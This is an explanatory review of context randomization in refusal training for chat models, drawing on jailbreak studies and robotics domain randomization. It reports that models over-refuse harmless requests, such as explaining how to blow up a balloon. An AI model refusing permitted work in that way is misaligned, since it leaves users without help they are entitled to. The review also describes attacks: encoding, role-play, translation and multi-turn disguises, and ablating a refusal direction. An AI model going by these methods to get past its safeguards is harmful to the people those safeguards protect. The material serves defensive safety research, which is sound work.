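# Randomizing context in safety training so that refusals generalize

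## Refusal training and the idea of varying its context

Refusal training is the stage of a chat model's development in which it learns to decline harmful requests. During pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large, varied body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. The model usually refuses when a user states a harmful request plainly, but it often fails to refuse when the same request arrives in a form that the refusal examples did not contain, such as inside a story, in a rarely used language, or at the end of a long document. One response is context randomization, in which developers draw the form of each safety example from a wide distribution, hoping that the model will learn to recognise a harmful request in any form. The idea resembles domain randomization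 in robotics, where engineers randomly vary a simulator's properties so that a controller trained there will work on a real machine.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. For example, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked chat models, "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" A training example could pair this prompt with an answer that would open with something like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explain that removing a road sign is illegal and may get somebody killed. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, call the opening the refusal statement and the explanation the rationale. Most answers in the safety dataset they used contain both.

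Training adjusts the model's weights so that the example answer becomes more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With $s$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the example answer, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. The dataset $D$ mixes refusals with ordinary requests and helpful answers, because a model fine-tuned on refusals alone tends to refuse everything.

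These datasets can be small. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained one model on 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful instructions and another on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model trained on data containing about 5% refusals responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Models that learn to refuse from so little data may learn it only shallowly.

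The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader (a fixed rule or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses both methods in sequence. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model is given the written safety policy along with each prompt, and training then teaches it to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. In the reinforcement stage, OpenAI used to reward the model for correctly refusing or complying. For GPT-5, it instead multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Under this newer scheme, a detailed answer that seriously violates the policy scores zero however useful it is, a curt refusal scores low, and a refusal that offers a lawful alternative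 scores higher.

The training method affects both the wording of a refusal and how the model computes it internally. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) in three open models. Fine-tuning on safety reasoning produced a distinct internal computation of refusal in all three models. A result about varied data under one method may therefore not hold under another.

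### Intent and context

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, write a prompt as

$$s = g(z, c)$$

where $z$ is the intent, meaning what the request asks for, and $c$ is the context. Context covers everything else about the prompt: its wording, format and language, the position of the request, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), the available tools and the earlier turns of the conversation. The function $g$ renders the two into actual text. One intent put into one context is a variant. The stop-sign request, for instance, could reach a model in any of these five ways:

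- as the plain English question above;
- as a table of jobs and equipment with one row left for the model to fill in;
- as one line in the middle of a long pasted document about road maintenance;
- as the same question in Welsh;
- as the fourth message of a chat that began with harmless questions about metal posts.

Anyone who reads Welsh can see that the same thing is at stake each time. The aim is for the model's decision to follow $z$ and ignore $c$, so that for any two contexts $c$ and $c'$

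$$P(\text{refuse} \mid g(z,c)) = P(\text{refuse} \mid g(z,c')).$$

Equality alone is not enough, because a model that never refuses satisfies it. The probability of refusal must also be high when $z$ is harmful and low when $z$ is harmless.

Ordinary training does not enforce this equality. It minimises error summed over all the training prompts, as Wang, Yao and colleagues point out, and a model can have a low total error while failing badly in one context. If a model responds correctly to four out of five variants of a prompt, its average is respectable, but an attacker can still use the fifth. Consistency training addresses the problem more directly, by training the model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain one.

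### Context that ought to matter

Making responses fully invariant to context would be a mistake, because some context changes the right answer. If the person asking about the stop sign works for a county road department and has a bent post to replace, a list of tools is ordinary help. A novelist may want a scene in which teenagers steal a sign at night, and the scene can work without usable instructions. Someone who asks for the question to be translated into French wants the translated question, not a list of tools. In each case, wording that looks incidental is evidence about $z$.

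An attacker can type the same words as a road worker or novelist with a legitimate request. A model that ignores every stated profession and fictional frame fails to help those users, but one that trusts them all is easy to fool. Format and language are safer to randomize, since you can infer almost nothing about a person's intentions from their asking in Welsh.

Yuan and colleagues raise a harder objection. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered one and refused the other, whose wording suggested bad intent slightly more openly. Training for invariance could remove this inconsistency, but no training can enable a model to infer intent from the text alone when two people with opposite purposes send exactly the same request. For such dual-use requests, which have both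 legitimate and harmful applications, Yuan and colleagues propose judging whether the answer itself would materially help someone do harm. Intent still matters under this policy: if a user declares a wish to hurt people, the model should refuse information that it could otherwise give.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models by holding a task fixed while changing the prompt's intent from benign to dual-use to malicious. The right response changes accordingly, from full help to limited help to refusal. Models also changed their behaviour in response to minor paraphrases. Context randomization should remove this sensitivity to wording while preserving sensitivity to intent.

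Developers' own rules make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has root-level rules that no developer or user can override, and guidelines that contextual cues can implicitly override. It also lets some rules vary with the user's age. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an October 2026 update added a subsection headed "consider context carefully", which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Training a model to behave consistently across contexts can go too far. Wang, Yao and colleagues added a penalty for behaving differently across contexts, and when they set it too high, overall accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to the penalty suppressing legitimate cues.

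### Fitting the examples without learning the intent

The supervised loss does not specify why a training prompt deserves a refusal. If every harmful example is a blunt English question with a violent verb, the rule "refuse blunt questions with violent verbs" fits the data about as well as "refuse requests for help with harm". The two rules lead to different behavior only on prompts outside the training set.

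Kim and Kim give an example of the first rule. They fine-tuned small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the usual refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, it answered only 39% of the harmless ones. Removing the stock refusal statement from the training answers and keeping the rationale raised that figure to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They conclude that the stock refusal statement encourages the model to rely on superficial cues.

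Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the cues back to particular training prompts. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful requests from the training data. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Their Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone. When the training data also included ordinary instructions, which were given 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71%. That rate fell to 45% for the loosest paraphrases, so the model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that closely resembled its training prompts.

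The same shortcut also fails in the dangerous direction. Wei and colleagues gave this failure its name, mismatched generalization: pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its refusals never reach. Their sharpest example was a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it. On a set of 32 harmful prompts, it answered 3% of the plain versions and 34% of the encoded ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not make sense of the encoding, so the attack got almost nothing out of it. These models are long gone, but the argument does not depend on them. Every new ability adds contexts in which a model can understand a harmful request, and refusal training has to keep up. (Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, where an attack sets the model's training to follow instructions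 against its training to be safe. Wider coverage does not obviously cure that.)

Wang, Qin and colleagues borrow an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, which they equate with the share of attacks that succeed, and $\lambda$ is error that no training removes. The middle term is the distance between training prompts and test prompts in the model's internal representations. In their refusal-trained model, the representations of plain harmful requests were well separated from those of helpful requests, while those of disguised requests were mixed in with the helpful ones.

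They also argue that the model already has the knowledge it needs. When they took the best of 128 sampled answers instead of the single most likely one, attack success fell by 60% on average. This test is lenient, because a model that refuses only 3% of the time has about a 98% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries. The result shows that the model can refuse under these attacks, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the request.

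### What would count as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. This rate depends on how outputs are judged. Wei and colleagues labelled them by hand and kept a separate category for unclear cases. Wang, Qin and colleagues used a classifier model. Xue and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases. That method could misclassify responses from a model trained with Kim and Kim's recipe, because such a model may decline by explaining that the act is illegal, without saying sorry.

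The success rate of unseen attacks is the informative measure of whether refusals generalize, since a low rate on attacks from the training data proves little. An attack is unseen if training included no attacks from its family, the group of attacks that disguise requests by the same kind of change. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, for example, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained on seven families and tested on fifteen others. Those fifteen were unseen only in the researchers' own training, because they started from models whose makers had already fine-tuned them on data that may have included some of the fifteen.

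A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations should also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In an extreme case, Xue and colleagues trained a model on refusal examples combined with about 22,000 general instructions. Attack success on their three harmful benchmarks fell to between 0 and 1.4%, but the model also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems.

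Wei and colleagues found evidence that Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, had learned to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play frames. But for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of their other attacks succeeded. The model seems to have learned that role-play is suspect, which is a fact about $c$.

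Training on more forms might teach the model to recognize the intent behind a request, or it might only give the model a longer list of forms to refuse. In terms of the inequality, a longer list brings the training prompts closer to the attacks on that list. Learning the intent would change the representation so that even a request in an unfamiliar form is represented near its plain version. The two outcomes would look alike on trained forms but differ on unseen attacks and on harmless requests written in the forms that attackers use.

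Results so far are mixed. Wu and colleagues put the same seven disguises on harmful and harmless requests, so that a disguise alone could not signal refusal, and trained the model to restate the plain request before answering. In one version of their method, average attack success on the fifteen unseen families fell from 47.2% to 9.7% across three small open models, though the restating step may explain part of the drop. Over-refusal on a benchmark of difficult harmless prompts also rose, from 26% to 56% in one of the three. Wang, Yao and colleagues got a less encouraging result from standard reinforcement learning on varied safety prompts, without their penalty. Group accuracy, the share of intents for which the model behaves correctly on every variant, was 71% on variants built like the training prompts and 14% on variants built by a different procedure.

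## Measuring how far refusals carry beyond the form they were taught in

A developer can measure how narrow a model's refusals are before changing any of its training. The procedure starts from a fixed set of harmful intents. The developer writes each intent in several forms that keep its meaning, sends every form to the model, and records which answers give real help with the harm. Let $u_{ij} = 1$ if the model helps with intent $i$ in form $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let form 0 be the plain request. Over $N$ intents, three rates describe the result:

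$$\text{plain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_{i0} \qquad \text{worst single form} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_{ij} \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j u_{ij}$$

Most benchmarks report only the plain rate. The rate for the worst single form measures the success of an attacker who uses one disguise for everything. The union rate counts an intent if any form of it gets through, so it measures the success of an attacker who tries every form. It is never lower than the worst-form rate. If the two are equal, every intent that gets through in any form also gets through in the worst one. A much higher union rate means that different intents get through in different forms.

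### Pairs of prompts with the same meaning

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) describes the ideal behind such a test: a safe response to one input should guarantee a safe response to every input with the same meaning. Since nobody has achieved this in general, the paper proposes working first on attacks that meet four criteria. First, the disguised and plain inputs must mean the same thing. This excludes attacks that add an instruction that conflicts with the model's safety training, because the addition changes the prompt's meaning. Second, a person must be able to explain the attack simply, so "translate the prompt into Welsh" qualifies but a pattern of tiny pixel changes does not. Third, the attack must work on several models. Fourth, it must work for many harmful goals without fresh tuning for each one.

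They then built linked datasets in which the same harmful instruction appears in one message or over several turns, and in one image or several. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% over several turns, but the same attacks did not always succeed in both formats. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only in a single message. Sampling noise would produce some successes in only one format, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between the two.

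A low attack success rate may mean that the model did not understand the request, rather than that it recognised the harm. The scoring tool that Broomfield and colleagues used gives zero both to a refusal and to an answer from a model that did not understand the question. Instructions in Welsh or Tamil inside images succeeded less often than English ones, but the models properly understood only 2.83% of them, compared with 44.82% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in ordinary text. Tests of this kind therefore need to check whether the model understood the instructions.

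Broomfield and colleagues also used the pairing as the basis for a defence. They had GPT-4o restate each input in plain English and blocked the input if GPT-4o refused the restatement. On two kinds of image attack, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. The model's existing refusals were enough to stop most of these attacks once the requests were in a familiar form.

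### One plain prompt against five forms

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the full comparison of plain form, worst form and union. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and wrote each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received identical text. The last column of the table shows the result of multiplying out each model's five rates as if its failures in different forms were independent.

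| Model | Plain form | Worst single form | Union of five forms | Union if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

All four rewordings made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer on average, with rates between 6.5% and 14.3%, but 13% of the 370 intents were handled safely in the plain form and got through in at least one other form. Across all the models, only six of the twenty comparisons between a rewording and the plain form were statistically significant. Five were decreases, and the one increase came from Chinese translation on GPT-4o-mini. No single form was the weak spot, unlike in earlier work on single disguises, such as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 study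 of requests in the past tense.

A union can only grow as forms are added, so random variation could produce the same result. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the plain prompts five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, using the setting that makes output most repeatable. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, but none of the 370 intents went from safe to unsafe in either model. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap is largest.

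Errors in judging are harder to rule out. A Claude model labelled the answers, and it agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of 185. On another sample, a second AI judge disagreed with it about 5% of the time. The judge labels each intent in five forms, so it has five chances to make a mistake, and the effect is small enough, at 5 to 13 percentage points, for such mistakes to matter. The repeated prompts suggest that random mislabelling is rare, but they would not reveal errors that occur only in one form, such as the mixed-language one.

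Rewording may also remove the harm, in which case the model is right to answer. Zhou and colleagues had the judge compare each rewording with its original. It rated the intent as preserved in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations and 94.1% of mixed-language prompts, but in only 82.4% of indirect questions, some of which had become abstract enquiries. That probably explains part of DeepSeek-V3's fall from 18.9% to 6.8% on indirect questions. Without the rewordings that lost the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union dropped only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so lost intent doesn't explain most of the gap.

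The same instability affects harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts from XSTest in the same ways and counted those that a model answered in plain form but refused in some other form. The share ranged from 6% for the two GPT models to 18% for DeepSeek-V3, which had newly failed on only 6.2% of the harmful intents. The harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes a larger test using only harmless prompts, with five paraphrases for each and a corpus of about 10,000 prompts.

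Averages also hide such flips outside safety. *SecJev* (2026) gave paraphrased questions to models that make computer-security decisions. On one task, accuracy changed by one point while 23% of individual decisions changed.

### Group accuracy

Group accuracy puts both kinds of failure into one number, since an intent counts only if the model refuses every variant of it when it is harmful, or answers every variant when it is harmless. With $c_{ij} = 1$ for correct behaviour on variant $j$ of intent $i$, and $m$ variants of each,

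$$\text{group accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}.$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of eight variants, and its failures on different variants are independent. Its group accuracy is then $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The model fails on at least one variant for about a third of the intents, even though its accuracy is high on each variant scored separately.

Correlation between failures can change this figure a lot, even if every form still scores 95%. If the same 5% of intents fail in every form, group accuracy is 95%. If no intent fails in more than one form, the failures cover 8 × 5% = 40% of intents, and group accuracy is 60%. In a more realistic case, 90% of intents never fail and 10% fail half the time in each form. Each form still scores 95%, and group accuracy is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5^8$, or almost exactly 90%.

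In the table above, the share of intents that fail in at least one form is far below what it would be if failures in different forms were independent, so certain intents are hard for a model in several forms. The overlap is greater for DeepSeek-V3 (25% observed against 58% under independence) than for Gemini 2.5 Pro (28% against 42%). If failures concentrate on the same intents, more training examples of those intents may help in whatever form they come, while scattered failures are a stronger reason to vary the form.

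Correlation also depends on how the variants were made. Three of the four rewordings in the canonical-prompt study used the same Chinese translation software, and variants from one tool tend to fail together, which inflates group accuracy. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw a steep drop on variants built by a different procedure, which shows how much the choice of procedure can matter. Adding variants can lower group accuracy but never raise it, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of variants. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting consistency across variants and the gap between known and new attacks alongside the usual benchmark score.

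### When sentence structure stands in for subject

None of these rates identifies the feature of a prompt that the model is relying on. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, isolated one candidate, which is sentence structure. They describe a sentence by its template, the sequence of its parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" runs adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A template $t$ becomes a misleading cue to a subject area $d$ when

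$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t),$$

that is, when it turns up far more often in that subject than in the data as a whole. A model can then learn to answer from the combination of subject and structure without taking in what the sentence says.

To see whether models do this, Shaib and colleagues took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a database derived from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own template and fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples. Then they asked for the same facts in templates used for a different type. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% correctly in the familiar template and 40% in a different type's template. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 93% to 42%.

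Changing the meaning while keeping the template had much less effect. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with antonyms, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Random words with the right parts of speech lowered that to 13%, so the model needed more than the grammatical pattern. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create this dependence, but the conditions favoured it, because real training data rarely ties a type of fact to a single sentence pattern. They found similar drops in GPT-4o on existing tasks but could not confirm what data OpenAI had trained it on.

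They then tested the idea on refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests in their original wording. Its training data included reasoning exercises that contained no refusals, and putting a phrase from those exercises before each request lowered the refusal rate to 2.5%. Synonyms in the same grammatical pattern lowered it only to 35.7%, and phrases from mathematics exercises raised it to 48%. If structure alone were responsible, the synonyms should have worked nearly as well as the original phrase, so familiar wording seems to account for much of the effect. The test also counted refusals rather than harmful answers, so a response that did the exercise instead of addressing the request would have counted as not refusing.

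Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence structure within each subject area. This matters for refusal training because structure can still predict whether the model should refuse, even in a dataset with many structures overall, if all the harmful chemistry questions are blunt and all the harmless ones are polite.

### Why training settles for a narrow rule

A model can stop learning from reinforcement learning before it has learned to judge requests by their intent. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed a reasoning model through safety training and compared its behaviour with and without the chat template, the fixed markers that surround each message. In the first 40 steps, reward climbed quickly and refusals came to depend more on the template. Between steps 40 and 100 that dependence shrank, but over-refusal kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret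 as a sign that the model was shifting towards relying on alarming keywords.

After that the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal faded. The method compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt, so the model learns little when nearly every answer earns full marks. The stages are an interpretation of four curves, but they suggest that easy training prompts do harm because the model can get full reward using the template and a few keywords. Prompts on which those cues give the wrong answer would preserve the training signal.

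Supervised training has a similar weakness, which stock refusals make worse. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both within about 100 steps and produced them almost perfectly on unseen harmful prompts. Learning to refuse this way takes no more understanding of the request than learning to recite an irrelevant sentence. The paper is mainly about how easily later fine-tuning erases such refusals, and this experiment did not test disguised prompts.

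### What the model's internals show

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers update in turn. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction $r$ in activation space. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise in *HARC*, computed it from activations just after the user's instruction. When they removed the component along $r$ from the activations, models stopped refusing harmful prompts, and when they added $r$, models refused harmless ones. If refusal depends on one signal, a disguised harmful request can avoid refusal just by weakening that signal.

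Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, offered an account of how fine-tuning produces such a switch. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with some content, such as "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb", and only some combinations are unsafe. Safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, but the change strongly affected unsafe inputs, left safe ones almost unaffected, and pushed the two into separate clusters.

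Jain and colleagues disguised inputs with task symbols that had the same function as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety data, much like a language missing from the refusal examples. The activations for successful attacks resembled those for safe inputs, and the weight change from fine-tuning barely affected them. Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models clustered undisguised safe and unsafe requests in the same way. On this account, refusals are narrow because fine-tuning adds a small correction that is triggered only when harmful inputs look familiar.

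Later work suggests that models sometimes still represent a disguised request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, distinct from the refusal direction that appears a few tokens later. To test the difference, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. Some attacks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place.

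The type of disguise appears to matter. Chua and colleagues found that assigning the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. The code result fits Jain and colleagues' account, but the persona result does not. Automated rewriting of the request lowered the harmfulness signal and raised the refusal signal, yet the model still complied, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses. *HARC* also reports that signs of harmfulness return while the model is writing its answer, too late to stop it. An older study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that the disguises that lowered the harmfulness signal most were not the most successful.

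In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) give the most direct evidence that a model can recognise harm and still comply. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form, and placed both in the same role-play. The difference between the model's activations for the two requests was strong at the request itself but weakened at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. Adding the lost difference back at those tokens restored refusals. Training for role-play would therefore have to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. For codes and rare languages, training may also have to teach the model to recognise the harm.

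Researchers also disagree about whether refusal is a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. After they removed the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

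A "harmfulness" direction may not track harm at all. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers for detecting malicious prompts from a model's activations had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction, and that simple counts of short word sequences did comparably well. The same objection could apply to the findings on disguises. Role-play keeps the words of the harmful request, while rewriting and code replace them. A direction that responded only to alarming words would therefore respond to role-play but less to rewriting and code, which is what Chua and colleagues observed. However, when Zhao and colleagues asked the model about harm, adding the direction changed its stated judgement, which counts against this explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues' pairs control for topic and grammar, but the harmful and harmless requests still differ in the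 words that make one of them harmful.

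## Choosing what to vary: lessons from domain randomization in robotics

A model may rely on stock phrases, sentence patterns, the chat template or alarming words instead of a request's intent. No training set can vary every such feature thoroughly, so developers have to choose which ones to vary. Robotics engineers faced a similar choice when they began training robots in simulators. A simulator gets friction, lighting and much else slightly wrong, and a network trained in it can come to depend on those errors and fail on the real machine. The engineers responded with domain randomization, which varies the simulator enough that the real world may fall within the range of conditions the network has learned to handle.

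### An object detector trained on unrealistic pictures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a simulator, which could supply the correct coordinates exactly. For each image they randomized:

- the number and shape of the other objects on the table, from zero to ten distractors;
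- the position of every object, and the surface pattern of the objects, table, floor, robot and background;
- the camera's position, angle and field of view;
- the number of lights, their positions and how they reflected off surfaces;
- the type and amount of noise in the image.

The surface patterns were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. The target's size and shape stayed fixed because the network had to use them to recognise it. The table's height also stayed fixed, because one image from an uncalibrated camera does not contain enough information to work out both height and position.

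The detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so part of the gap between simulation and reality remained. The accuracy was still good enough for practical use. A robot guided by two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many in heavy clutter.

To find out which variations mattered, Tobin and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the average error on real photographs, in centimetres:

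| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Removing distractors from training quadrupled the error on cluttered scenes but barely changed the error on a bare table. An engineer who tested only on bare tables would have seen no reason to include distractors. Similarly, plain-prompt benchmarks can mislead developers about how models handle requests buried in long documents.

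Accuracy also depended on the number of surface patterns. With 10,000 training images, it fell sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 patterns. With 1,000 patterns, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so in small datasets varying the patterns mattered more than varying the object positions. A position on a table of fixed height is just two numbers, and a network can interpolate between the positions it has seen. Harmful intents have no such simple layout, so for safety datasets the result supports varying context more strongly than it supports using fewer intents.

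Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, propose that a variation should change something that also varies in the real world while leaving the task unchanged. The values need not be realistic, so a tabletop colour that no laboratory has used is fine. But if the robot's task is to reach a red target, recolouring the target changes the task. They also found that transfer improved further when they added a training objective that explicitly encourages invariance.

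For refusals, the rule is to vary a feature of the context only if users' prompts actually differ in it and changing it doesn't change the right response. The language of the prompt meets both conditions. A stated profession doesn't, because it can change the right response, as the road worker's request showed. A variation that meets both conditions may still not be worth including. In the robotics experiments, image noise met both, since real photographs contain noise and noise doesn't move the object, but leaving it out of training raised the error by at most 0.1 cm.

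### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone still has to decide how far to vary each property. If the ranges are too narrow, they may miss the real world, and if they are too wide, training becomes slow or fails. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe how OpenAI automated the decision. In their method, automatic domain randomization, the simulator draws each property $\lambda_i$ (friction, say) evenly from a range:

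$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H)$$

When training a controller, both ends of every range start at the value measured on the real robot, so at first there is no variation at all. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one property at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its range, drawing all the others as usual.
2. Run the current policy in that simulation and record how well it does.
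3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.

The policy always trains on simulations drawn from the current randomization ranges, which widen only as fast as it learns to cope with them.

To test transfer, Akkaya and colleagues had a robot hand turn a block to match a series of target orientations. They gave each policy ten trials on the real hand and counted consecutive successes, up to 50. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the robot. One trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. Both simulation scores were measured using the hand-set ranges, and they did not predict the difference on the robot. The policy trained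 longest, which also had the widest ranges, averaged 32.0 on the robot, but it used more computing power too, so the wider ranges may not explain all of the improvement.

Hand-set ranges had worked better in OpenAI's previous project. A policy from that project averaged 18.8 successes when the team first tested it, but 4.0 after they changed the robot and its surroundings. Engineers had tuned the policy's ranges to one version of the hardware. Safety data built around the attacks known at the time could become outdated in the same way.

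The vision system for the Rubik's cube shows how misleading performance under training conditions can be. Without randomization, its average error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Policies also learned faster when the team widened the ranges gradually than when it fixed them at their final width from the start, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. A developer could copy this for refusals by starting with plain requests and adding contexts as the model's performance improves. Document length and number of turns can be increased step by step, but languages have no natural order, so the developer would need to choose one, such as the model's current failure rate in each. The threshold for adding contexts would also have to count correct answers to harmless requests. Otherwise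 a model that refused everything would always meet it, and the ranges would keep growing while the model learned nothing useful.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out when a policy trained this way should succeed without any real-world practice. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds, each with its own physics. Let $V_w(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in world $w$ over $H$ steps. Ideal domain randomization finds the policy with the best average:

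$$\pi_{DR} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{w} V_w(\pi)$$

The sim-to-real gap is the reward that this policy loses in the real world $w^*$, compared with a policy that is optimal there:

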